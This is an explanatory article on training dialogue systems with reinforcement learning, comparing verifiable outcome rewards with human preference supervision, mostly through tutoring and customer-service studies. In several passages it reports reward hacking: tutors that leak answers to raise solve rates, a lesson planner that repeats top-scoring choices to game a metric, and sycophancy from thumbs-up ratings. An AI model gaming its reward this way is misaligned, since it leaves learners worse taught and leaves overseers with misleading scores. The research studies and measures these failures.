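# Verifiable Outcome Rewards and Human Preference Supervision in Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue

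## How reinforcement learning trains a dialogue system, and where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that rates what it did, and changes so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of dialogue systems (chatbots, automated tutors, customer-service agents) use reinforcement learning late in training, after a language model has learned to write fluent text. Choosing where the reward comes from is harder for conversation than for chess or arithmetic, because most conversations have no final score or answer key.

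People can supply the reward by reading two conversations and saying which is better. A program can also supply it by checking the result, for example whether a student solves the problem after a tutoring session, or whether an airline's database holds the right booking after a call. Researchers disagree about which source produces systems that help people more, and many now combine them.

### Conversation as a series of decisions

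The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy, and training looks for the policy that collects the most reward over the whole run. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes how this worked for the telephone systems of the time. In a flight-booking system, the state recorded whether the origin, destination, date and time were each unknown, known or confirmed. The system chose from a short list of actions, such as asking for one item or verifying all of them.

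Language models made those hand-drawn lists unnecessary. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics tutor for which the state is everything said so far and the action is the tutor's next utterance. The student's reply is then added to the transcript, creating the next state. The student is therefore what the formalism calls the transition, the part of the environment that turns an action into a new state. Students may react differently to the same hint, so the tutor cannot know which state its utterance will lead to.

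*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the user of a general assistant in the same way, except that the user has a goal the assistant never sees directly and must infer from the messages. The transcript is therefore, strictly speaking, only an observation of the state.

A rollout is one complete conversation generated during training. In the tutoring experiment of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, each rollout starts from one of 10,000 mathematics problems. The student, also a language model, opens half the conversations with an attempted solution, and the tutor opens the other half by asking for one. The conversation runs until the tutor ends it or it reaches 16 turns. In a post-test, the student then answers the problem several times with the conversation in view, and a program calculates the solve rate, which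 is the share of answers that match the known solution. The solve rate makes up most of the reward. A penalty is subtracted when other models flag a problem with the teaching, such as answer leakage, where the tutor gives away the solution it should help the student find.

An outcome reward is a score for the result of a whole conversation rather than for each reply. It suits tutoring because a question may help the student only several turns later. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), policies trained on feedback about whole conversations clearly outperformed policies trained on feedback about single turns in a simulated teaching task. Despite the paper's title, the feedback in this test came from a language model, Gemini Ultra.

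### The GRPO update

A solve rate of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one, so the raw reward is a bad guide to what the policy should change. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, deals with this by comparing rollouts of the same task. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, each rollout receives an advantage:

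$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues use groups of eight sessions. As a simplified example, suppose two sessions succeed and score 1, while six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful session gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of what the tutor wrote in the successful sessions and lowers it for the rest. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no information about what to do differently. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) describes, to avoid dividing by zero in such cases.

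The update applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the tutor produced in that rollout, so it does not distinguish hints that helped from hints that didn't. A useless remark in a successful session becomes more likely along with the useful ones, and only comparison over many sessions can cancel this error. The student's turns remain in the transcript as context, but a mask excludes them from the update because the goal is to improve the tutor's lines and the student model stays fixed.

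Two further terms keep each step small. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives them in their usual form. The first, a clip, removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance from its value at the time of the rollout. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model. GRPO takes the clip from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward from a given state. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need that network.

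When nearly all the rollouts in a group receive the same reward, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives any rollout that differs a large advantage. A single success among eight, for example, gets about +2.65. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes a proposal to drop the division for this reason. Doing so also weakens the signal from hard problems that the policy has only just begun to solve.

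The formula is the same whatever the source of $r_i$. In *DeepSeekMath*, the scores came from a model trained using a rule that checked final answers. GRPO and automatic checking often appear together, but a developer can use one without the other.

### Who plays the user, and who scores

A verifiable reward is a score computed by a fixed automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In its method, a function tests whether the output matches a known answer or obeys a stated constraint, and gives a fixed reward if it does and zero otherwise.

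Preference supervision instead starts from people's judgements of which of two replies or conversations is better. Nobody can read every rollout, so developers usually train a reward model on a sample of those judgements to predict which output people would prefer, then use it to score the rollouts. Collecting the judgements is expensive, which the survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) lists first among the method's limitations. A cheaper substitute is a judge model, a language model prompted to score a conversation, normally against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Suh and colleagues have two judge models rate each conversation from 0 to 10 and use the average as the reward.

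Training a dialogue system on conversations requires someone for it to talk to, as well as a way of scoring. A user simulator is a model that plays the user, and it is called a simulated student when that user is a learner. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the simulator's task as producing a participant's next utterance from the conversation so far and whatever is known about that participant. A role-playing simulator is a general language model prompted to act as a user. A learned simulator is a model fine-tuned on records of real users to reproduce their behaviour. A simulator's fidelity is how closely its behaviour matches that of the people it represents.

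The word "verifiable" describes the scoring and leaves open who was talking. Any kind of user can go with any kind of scorer:

| | A program scores | A model scores | A person scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A person plays the user** | Check that a real caller's task was completed | Reward model's rating of a reply to a real user | User's thumbs-up; expert's choice between two tutoring dialogues |
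| **A simulator plays the user** | Simulated student's post-test; check of a customer-service database | Judge model's rating of a simulated chat | Reader's choice between two simulated chats |

A database check can give a precise score. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64 and the final database is identical to the one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues argue that such comparisons can replace "subjective and noisy human judgments", and they are right when the question is whether the agent changed the right records. But Mei Davis is simulated by GPT-4,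 which follows a paragraph of instructions that also describes her as in debt, sad today and "very brief". The language model generates how she phrases the request, what she forgets to mention and how she takes a refusal.

The simulated student's post-test depends even more on the simulator. The program only compares numerical answers, while a language model generates the student's confusion, responses to hints and test answers. If that model recovers after hints that would leave a real twelve-year-old confused, the solve rate will rise, but the tutor may be no better, even if the program grades every answer correctly.

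When a real user rates a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the same person takes part in the conversation and scores it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) disclosed that an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had used these ratings as an additional reward signal. This method doesn't require a simulated user, but it records only the rating the user chose to give.

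An expert's choice also relies on people both to hold the conversation and to judge it. In the evaluation of *LearnLM* (2024), Google's tutoring model, experienced tutors played learners in written scenarios and worked through the same lesson with two systems. Other experts read both transcripts and judged which system had tutored better. The evaluation used these choices to compare finished systems. For training, raters labelled individual turns, and a reward model learned from the labels. The learner's behaviour in the evaluation was still partly made up, since a tutor with an advanced degree was pretending not to understand.

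Researchers sometimes use the same model as both the simulated user and the scorer. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model for emotional support against simulated users that update an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The reward is the final score divided by 100. They call it verifiable because each change in the score follows from written reasoning about the user's persona, goals and situation. That reasoning is useful for tracing how the score was reached, but there is nothing outside the simulator to check the score against, as there is for the answer to a sum. By the definition in *Tulu 3*, the reward is a judge model's rating.

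Replacing the simulator while keeping the scoring the same isolates the simulator's effect. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment where people played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks under the same database check. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance with a simulator and its performance with people.

Two other problems can arise with any score. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, as when a tutor raises the solve rate by telling students the answer. Over-optimisation is continuing to train after a higher measured score stops meaning better real performance.

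### A short history

Simulated users are older than chatbots built on language models. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 2000) proposed treating the design of a dialogue system as an optimisation problem and showed how to map such a system onto a Markov decision process. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2000), from AT&T Labs, tested the idea on real callers to NJFun, a telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey. NJFun had to choose when to ask open questions and when to confirm what it had heard, which allowed 2<sup>42</sup> possible policies, over four trillion. The team let the system choose at random among sensible options, recorded whether callers completed their tasks, and computed the best policy from the results, and the task completion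 rate rose.

Real callers were expensive, so Singh and colleagues had to keep the description of each state very small to learn anything from the calls they had. Schatzmann and colleagues noted that one research system of the time had around 10<sup>87</sup> possible dialogue states, while the available collections held about a thousand annotated dialogues. The usual remedy was to fit a statistical model of the user to recorded dialogues, then let the dialogue system practise against that model for as long as the researchers liked, including with strategies that nobody had tried on a person. As early as 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues observed in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* that strategies learned this way were "rarely evaluated in actual user trials".

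Reinforcement learning from human feedback developed separately. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing programs and simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. By 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had used the approach to train language models to follow instructions. The usual set-up scored one reply to a fixed prompt, so nobody had to play the user.

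Verifiable rewards became prominent from 2024 in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with the solution or run the code. *DeepSeekMath* introduced the group-relative training algorithm in February of that year, *Tulu 3* named the approach in November, and DeepSeek's R1 model then applied group-relative training on a larger scale. Tutoring and emotional support, unlike mathematics problems, need a second speaker, so researchers who applied these methods there in 2025 brought back the simulated user, this time as a language model. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their tutor entirely on simulated students and list the lack of validation with real students as a limitation.

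## The case for outcome tests

Supporters of outcome tests first point to their low cost. One training run by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues covers about a fifth of their 10,000 problems, with eight tutoring conversations per problem, or roughly 16,000 conversations. They estimate that the run costs $400 for two days on four graphics processors. That is about two and a half cents per conversation, including the simulated student, the marking and the updates to the tutor. A person who spent five minutes on each transcript would need more than 1,300 hours.

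A reward model reduces the amount of human rating needed, but it learns from ratings of an earlier version of the policy. As training changes the policy, its conversations become less like the rated ones, and the reward model's predictions become less reliable. The developer must then either collect new ratings or keep training on outdated ones. A post-test measures the results of the tutor's latest conversations, so it does not become outdated in this way.

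Raters also often judge one reply at a time. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) argue in *The Assistance Dilemma* that this rewards immediate helpfulness. A tutor that asks a useful question then looks worse than one that explains everything at once. An outcome reward avoids this problem. People can compare whole conversations too, as the experts who evaluated LearnLM did, but long transcripts take more time to read, which brings back the problem of cost.

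Finally, an outcome test measures the goal itself. A tutor might sound excellent without being able to keep track of a curriculum or estimate what a student knows, and Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) object in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* that the expert comparisons behind LearnLM don't directly test either ability.

### Silver and Sutton on consequences

A more ambitious argument is that human judgement limits what a system can learn. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call the usual method "human prejudgement", because an expert decides whether a piece of health advice, for example, is good before anyone has followed it. A system that learns from these judgements can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate, so they expect its performance to hit an "impenetrable ceiling".

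"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes grounded rewards, which measure what happened in the world after the system acted. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. The paper's main evidence comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs based on years of human work, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

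Extending those successes to conversation is difficult because a simulated student only stands in for the person a tutor will eventually teach, whereas a proof checker is the real environment for a formal proof. Silver and Sutton themselves observe that earlier game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended reality, and training a tutor on a simulated exam makes tutoring a closed problem again.

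Silver and Sutton allow grounded rewards to come from people as well as programs. If someone eats a cake and reports that it was tasty, that report is a grounded reward because it describes a consequence, whereas a professional's opinion of the recipe is prejudgement. By the same standard, a learner's report after a lesson is better grounded than an expert's reading of the transcript. Silver and Sutton would also let users correct the system through a learned reward function, which selects signals to suit the user's stated goal and adjusts when the user reports dissatisfaction.

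Tutoring offers some evidence that a system can discover good strategies from results. The tutor that Macina and colleagues trained more than doubled how often it pressed students to justify their reasoning, although the reward did not include this. The same training nearly eliminated another useful practice, gradually withdrawing help and setting independent work. That practice helps students after the conversation ends, but the reward covered only a single conversation about a single problem, and a tutor can only discover strategies whose benefits appear before the outcome is measured.

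### From a tutoring session to a reward

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues provide the clearest worked example of an outcome test in tutoring. They choose problems that have a single numerical answer and that the student model, Llama 3.1 8B, solves in 1% to 60% of 64 attempts, which leaves room for a tutor to help. On average, the student solves 25% of the problems unaided, while the tutor's starting model, Qwen2.5 7B, solves 66%. The tutor sees the problem but not its answer.

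The two models then talk. The student's instructions say that it may or may not know how to solve the problem, that a test will follow, and that it had best collaborate with the teacher. The post-test then gives the solve rate over $K$ answers $\hat{s}^{(k)}$, where $s$ is the known answer:

$$r_{\text{sol}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[\hat{s}^{(k)} = s]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With $K = 8$, the tutor receives a reward of 0.75 if the student gets six answers right.

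A separate judge model, Qwen2.5 14B, reads the transcript under two sets of instructions. One asks whether the tutor gave away the answer or solved key steps without involving the student. The other concerns manner: it tells the judge to reject a tutor whose messages are too long, who dominates the conversation, who switches language or who breaks off mid-sentence. The judge gives two verdicts under each set, and all four must be "accept". In that case $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1, and a single rejection makes it 0. The whole reward is

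$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

The reward for an accepted conversation is therefore its solve rate, and the reward for a rejected one is its solve rate minus $\lambda$, the penalty weight. In a "hard" variant, a rejected conversation receives $-\lambda$ however well the student did afterwards. The reward also includes small bonuses and penalties for formatting and length, but the example below leaves them out.

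Suppose the tutor holds four conversations, A to D, about one problem, with solve rates of 0.75, 1.0, 0.25 and 0.5, and leaks the answer only in B. At $\lambda = 0$ the rewards are the solve rates. Their mean is 0.625 and their standard deviation is about 0.280, so B gets an advantage of (1.0 − 0.625) / 0.280, or about +1.34. At $\lambda = 0.75$, B's reward falls to 0.25, the mean to 0.4375 and the standard deviation to about 0.207.

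| Conversation | Solve rate | Judge's verdict | Advantage at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 0.75 | Advantage at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | accept | +0.45 | 0.75 | +1.51 |
| B | 1.00 | reject | +1.34 | 0.25 | −0.90 |
| C | 0.25 | accept | −1.34 | 0.25 | −0.90 |
| D | 0.50 | accept | −0.45 | 0.50 | +0.30 |

Without the penalty, training reinforces conversation B, in which the tutor leaked the answer, more than any other. The penalty makes training discourage B exactly as much as C, in which the tutor withheld the answer but the student usually failed. It also changes D's advantage from negative to positive, because GRPO compares each conversation with the group average, which the leak no longer raises.

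The hard variant at the same $\lambda$ gives B a reward of −0.75 and an advantage of −1.65. B's low reward pulls the group average down enough to give C an advantage of +0.11. Training then reinforces C, a weak lesson, because B broke the rules.

The penalty $\lambda$ discourages a leaking conversation only when the conversation's solve rate minus $\lambda$ is less than the average reward of the others in its group. In the example the others average 0.5, so B equals the average at $\lambda = 0.5$ and any higher value discourages it. On a difficult problem where the honest conversations average only 0.1, a successful leak still earns 0.25 at $\lambda = 0.75$ and remains the best option. Most of the training problems are this difficult. If the judge rejects every conversation in a group, subtracting $\lambda$ from all of them leaves their relative rewards unchanged, so which ones are reinforced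 depends only on solve rate, whereas in the hard variant such a group has no reward differences to learn from.

### What the trained tutors did

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 new problems with the same student model. They measured the gain as the rise in the student's solve rate after tutoring, in percentage points. Gemma 3 27B, which is from a different model family, judged whether the tutor had leaked the solution.

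| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Trained, hard variant with hidden reasoning, λ = 1 | 20.5 | 6.9% |
| Trained on the judges' verdicts without the solve rate | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| Trained on stored preference pairs | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5 7B | 11.3 | 29.3% |
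| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the tutor learned to give away answers. The student's solve rate rose from roughly 25% to about 60%, close to the tutor's own 66%, as one would expect if the tutor solved the problems and the student copied. With the penalty at 0.75, the tutor kept about 70% of that gain and leaked the answer in one conversation out of nine. Its gain was more than double the untrained model's, and it leaked almost two-thirds less often.

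The row without the solve rate is the best evidence that the outcome test helps. A tutor trained only to satisfy the judges raised the solve rate by 7.6 points, less than the untrained model did. It had learned to avoid giving answers away, but not how to help the student reach them.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present a conversation from the $\lambda = 0.75$ tutor as a model of good guidance, apparently without noticing that the tutor reaches the wrong answer. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the square key and gets 9. The number entered must have been 81, so the correct key would have given 81², or 6,561. The tutor uses friendly questions to lead the student to 81, then congratulates the student. Neither set of judging instructions includes a check of the mathematics, but a program that compares the answer with 6,561 would mark it wrong.

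The penalty weight $\lambda$ is hard to set, though, because raising it doesn't steadily reduce leakage. Leakage is 10.6% at 0.75, 18.4% at 1.0, 15.1% at 1.25, and 5.4% at 1.5. Anyone who wants a particular balance has to train several tutors and compare them.

LearnLM, which Google trained partly on educators' judgements, rarely leaks answers and barely raises the solve rate. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it withholds too much when students need direct help. But their own tutors had trained on thousands of conversations with this student model and LearnLM had not, which may also explain the difference in solve rate. The ranking reverses under a separate reward model for teaching quality, which played no part in the training and scored LearnLM at 6.8 and the $\lambda = 0.75$ tutor at 3.9.

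The row for preference pairs does not test human preference either. This baseline used a multi-turn form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Judge models ranked all 36,000 pairs automatically, without human comparisons, and no real student took part at any stage. The conversations came from the model before training. The result therefore favours learning from fresh conversations over learning from stored ones, but it does not show how well people's judgements would have done.

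### A post-test that telling can't raise

$\lambda$ is needed because the student answers the same problem with the tutor's words still in view. Telling the student the answer therefore raises one part of the reward, while the penalty lowers another. Macina and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the earlier one, changed the test instead of tuning $\lambda$.

Their student is tutored on one problem and then attempts a variant with different numbers or a different story. They built 8,671 such pairs. Before the post-test, a program replaces everything the tutor said with a placeholder such as "(hidden)". The student sees only its own side of the conversation, as though it had kept its notes and lost the teacher's. If $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the student's solve rate on the variant before tutoring and $p_{\text{post}}$ the rate afterwards, an improvement counts as

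$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

This is the student's improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. Going from 0.2 to 0.6 gives 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 gives 0.1 / 0.2, which is also 0.5. A judge model then checks that everything the tutor stated was correct and that the tutor did not give away the solution. A conversation that fails either check gets a fixed penalty. Because giving away the solution no longer raises the gain, the penalty does not have to be balanced against it, and the same settings worked for models from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

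The new test was better, but it still needed a language model as judge to keep the tutor from giving away the solution. When Macina and colleagues removed the two conditions, the tutor gave it away in 61% of conversations, with the same simulated gain. Doing so no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, and training by comparison does not discourage a behavior that leaves the reward unchanged. The test would have this weakness even if success on a variant amounted to learning, which is a separate question.

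### Checking a database, and checking a plan

Customer service allows a stricter check, because the agent's work leaves a record. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues multiply two scores, each either 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first score is for the final database, and the second is for the information in the agent's messages. For Mei Davis, the customer with the water bottle, the agent may look up anything, but the only change it may make is to process the bottle's return with a refund to the right credit card. If the agent fails on either score, the reward is 0.

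This kind of test only works if each task has exactly one right ending, and ensuring that takes human effort. If the instructions don't specify a payment method, the simulated customer may name different cards on different runs, and an agent that does everything properly can fail. Yao and colleagues wrote each task, ran an agent on it, looked for ambiguities and revised the wording, with more than 40 trial runs for each of the 115 shop tasks. People did the judging once per task, in advance, instead of once per conversation, which saves a lot of work for anyone who runs the tasks thousands of times.

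Of the signals described here, the database check best fits the word "verifiable", but it can still be wrong or incomplete. Yao and colleagues say a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient", because an agent could break the shop's rules by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm, yet still leave the database in the correct state. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* notes that later audits found faults in some of the tasks and rewards.

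τ-bench began as an evaluation, but researchers now train on this kind of check. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes training on 80 shop tasks from its successor, τ²-bench, with pass or fail as the reward. The shop setting suits this reward because the simulated customer has no tools and so can't complete the task for the agent.

A single pass or fail per conversation, however, does not separate good steps from bad ones. When a conversation fails, GRPO discourages a correct lookup as much as the wrong return that followed it. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) examines extra rewards for individual steps. A small reward of 0.3 for looking something up was misleading, because lookups did not predict whether a conversation would succeed. The remedy was to measure which steps did distinguish successes from failures and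 to set the reward for lookups to zero.

A program can also check the outcome of some everyday arrangements between people. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 180 scenarios in which two models with private information must agree on a plan. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. Leo should present in her place if she can't attend and review a slide if she can, but only Maya knows whether she can attend. After the conversation, each model separately records the plan they agreed on, and a program checks that the two records match and fit both sets of private facts. Every scenario has two versions with no correct plan in common, so an agent that always makes the same offer, however kind, will fail at least one.

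A judge model also checked the conversations for false claims and contradictions. Of the conversations that a judge had rated at least 8 out of 10 for achieving the goal, 36% failed the combined check. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had similar scores for achieving their goals (9.61 and 9.54), but Luna passed the combined check in 52% of tasks and Gemini in 82.5%. This is good evidence that a conversation can read well and still have a bad outcome, although all the ratings came from language models rather than humans.

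Training on the checked outcomes helped a little. After 384 practice conversations, the best method raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3 8B, from 20.4% to 28.3%. The part that a program checks rose only from 49.6% to 52.9%, even though it made up 80% of the reward. Most of the improvement was in the part that a judge model decides, which rose from 25.8% to 35.4%.

### Predicted answers and simulated feelings

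In the tutoring experiments, only the marking is verifiable, since models play the student and judge leaks. *StudentSim* (2026) shows how much the choice of student can matter. A chess tutor's reward depended on the quality of the move a simulated student played after reading the tutor's advice. When GPT-5.4 played the student, the trained tutor was less accurate than one without reinforcement learning and made more severe factual errors. Training with a purpose-built student model and two extra scores for the tutor's explanation produced a better tutor.

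Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, don't have a student answer at all when they compute the reward. They use a model that reads the dialogue up to the tutor's latest message and predicts the probability $y$ that the student's next answer will be correct. GPT-4o rates the same message against a rubric, which gives a score $r$ between 0 and 1. The two combine as

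$$s = w\,y + (1 - w)\,r$$

with $w$ normally at 0.5. For each point in a dialogue they collect candidate messages from human tutors and three language models. When two candidates differ by more than 0.1, the better one becomes the preferred half of a training pair. An 8-billion-parameter model first learns to imitate GPT-4o's messages, then trains on 9,662 of these pairs with DPO.

The predicted chance of a correct answer rose to 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors, and the rubric score stayed level with GPT-4o's. But the tutor was trained to score well on the same predictor that produced the 0.65, and that predictor is moderately accurate. Given one message that led to a correct answer and one that didn't, it ranks the first higher about 76% of the time. That figure comes from dialogues in which GPT-3.5 played the students.

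One dialogue shows how the tutor improved. A seller buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half-dozen, and the student confuses the seller's income with her profit. GPT-4o works out the profit on a half-dozen and tells the student to calculate the total again. The trained tutor asks what $50 divided by 2 is, and the predicted chance of a correct answer rises from 0.59 to 0.84. Breaking a problem into smaller steps is often good teaching, but it is also the easiest way to get more correct answers, since almost anyone can halve 50. Scarlatos and colleagues found, however, that most of the tutor's questions required more than simple arithmetic.

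Two student volunteers also ranked candidate messages by how likely each was to produce a correct answer, and on average they ranked the trained tutor's messages highest. But their rankings hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.06 on a scale where 1 means identical order. The rankings are therefore weak support, and the disagreement suggests that people find this prediction very hard.

This reward isn't verifiable, because both of its parts are models' estimates. It also isn't an outcome reward, because it covers only one turn ahead. There is a practical reason to accept that short horizon. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that frequent rewards for single turns are easier for a model to learn from but also easier to game, while delayed rewards are closer to measuring student learning but are noisier and depend more on the simulator.

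All the tutoring tests so far also need a right answer. Tio and colleagues point out that this requirement excludes subjects where understanding is open-ended, such as the humanities. Emotional support is even harder to test, because there is no answer to look up and the outcome is how someone feels.

In RLVER, Wang and colleagues use the simulated user's final emotion score as the reward. They chose an explicit score with written reasons because a learned reward model is opaque and a policy can exploit its mistakes. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the Sentient Benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4, and barely changed its score on a mathematics test.

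The benchmark and the training use the same simulation framework and, by default, the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, to play the user. The result therefore shows that the policy learned to satisfy this kind of simulated user. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the emotion scores correlated strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. This is some reason to think the scores reflect more than the simulator's particular behavior.

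The correlation doesn't make the scores verifiable, because they change when the researchers rewrite the simulated user. The same trained model scored 59.6 instead of 79.2 when the simulated user was more reserved and harder to please.

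## The case for human preference

Supporters of human preference argue that tact, timing, honesty and fit to the person all matter in a conversation, and that none of these can be checked against a correct answer. Researchers can lower an emotional-support score just by rewriting the simulated user, even if the system comforts real people as well as before. Supporters would rather ask the person who had the conversation, or someone who knows the work well enough to judge it.

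### What people notice

Educational research has not produced a definition of good teaching that a program could check. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), Google's first report on LearnLM, cites a review that drew thirty principles of instruction from only nine sources. Most of the underlying studies covered a narrow setting, so their findings are hard to generalise. Google's team also tried describing good teaching in the model's prompt. This worked for simple habits such as asking for the student's grade level, but the team concluded that "most pedagogy is too nuanced to be explained with prompting". Preference supervision only requires teachers to recognise good teaching, which they can often do even when they could not have specified it in advance.

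*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) describes a student who works out 6 × 9 + 2 and answers 99. One tutor explains that multiplication comes before addition and invites another try. A second tutor writes only, "Great try! What was your first step?" On a weighted checklist of eight teaching qualities, the first reply scored 4.55, the maximum, and the second scored 3.30, mainly because it did not locate the mistake. Human annotators preferred the second because it led the student to do the reasoning. The arithmetic also supports their choice, since adding before multiplying gives 66, so the mistake the first tutor corrected does not explain the answer 99. The second tutor's question might reveal the mistake that does.

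People can also notice a failure that nobody thought to test for. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) describes an automatic metric of how well a lesson plan suits a learner. Each plan has five activities with five teaching choices each. Lookup tables score every choice against the learner's situation, and the metric is the average of the 25 scores. The researchers took the cases where a leading model scored worst and fine-tuned an open model to do better on them. The metric rose from +0.05 to +0.42 on a scale from −1 to +1. But the average rating from 31 trained educators, who did not know which plans were which, fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

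The tuned model had learned to repeat the highest-scoring choice in all five activities, as though the learner never progressed. The educators noticed the repetition, which would not show up in an average of separate scores. The model was fine-tuned on a single metric, without reinforcement learning, but any reward that adds up independent scores for each turn has the same weakness.

Human judgement also doesn't need a simulator. A rater can read a real student's conversation and say which of two possible next replies is better. The policy can then be trained on such conversations, writing one reply at a time for a reward model to score, so a simulated student's quirks can't distort the reward.

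### From comparisons to a reward

Two raters may mean different things by "seven out of ten", so developers usually ask for comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, published by two statisticians in 1952, turns comparisons into scores. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y^+$ and $y^-$ two possible replies, and $r$ the score of a reply. The probability that a rater prefers $y^+$ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

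If the two replies score 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, the model predicts that raters will prefer the first reply about 69% of the time. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Training minimises its average surprise at the raters' choices:

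$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose the first reply and 1.17 if the rater chose the second. The unexpected choice therefore moves the scores further.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every reply can be scored on a single scale. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can fit those preferences. When the model predicts a 69% preference, the reward is also the same whether every rater found the choice close or 69% firmly hold one view of teaching and the rest hold the opposite view.

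The policy then learns to write replies with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

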